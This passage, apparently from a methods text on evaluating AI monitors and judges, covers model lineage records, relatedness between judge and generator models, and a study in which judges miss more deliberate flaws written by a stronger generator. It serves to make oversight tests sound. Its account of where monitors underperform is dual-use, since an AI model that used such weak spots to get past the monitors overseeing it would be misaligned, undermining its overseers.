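Lineage records also go out of date, for example when a company updates the model behind a commercial name without changing the name. Each entry in a disclosure table therefore needs a date and an exact model version. Missing entries are hard to infer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found many cases where a recorded trait, such as language or licence, differed between a model and its parent. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base of a 7-billion-parameter R1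 distillation from its tokenizer and size alone, which pointed to the general Qwen2.5 model instead of the mathematics version that DeepSeek had used.

### Excluding the strongest generator

Avoiding related generators can make a test worse if the monitor's own family includes the model that writes the most convincing transcripts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how much the choice of generator can matter. The study tested seven judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a deliberate flaw. For 200 questions, the researchers replaced the flawed answers with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping the questions, the correct answers and the instructions the same.

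All seven judges did worse on Claude's flawed answers, by 17.8 points on average, but their ranking stayed largely the same. GPT-4o had rated the flaws in both sets as about equally subtle, so this check didn't reflect the difference in difficulty.

Suppose a developer builds a judge on a Claude model and excludes Claude as a generator to avoid relatedness. If the replacement generator's flaws are as easy to spot as the original ones in that study, the judge's score could rise by far more than the few points that relatedness typically adds. The test would then overstate the judge's ability, even with no known links between the judge and the generator.

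The developer could instead keep the strongest generator in a crossed design, where inflation can be estimated, and report results on its data separately. Another option is to have the strongest model plan the scenarios and an unrelated model act them out. This would remove the related model's phrasing from the agent's messages, but the related model would still determine the plot, including any tendency to have the agent announce what it is about to do.
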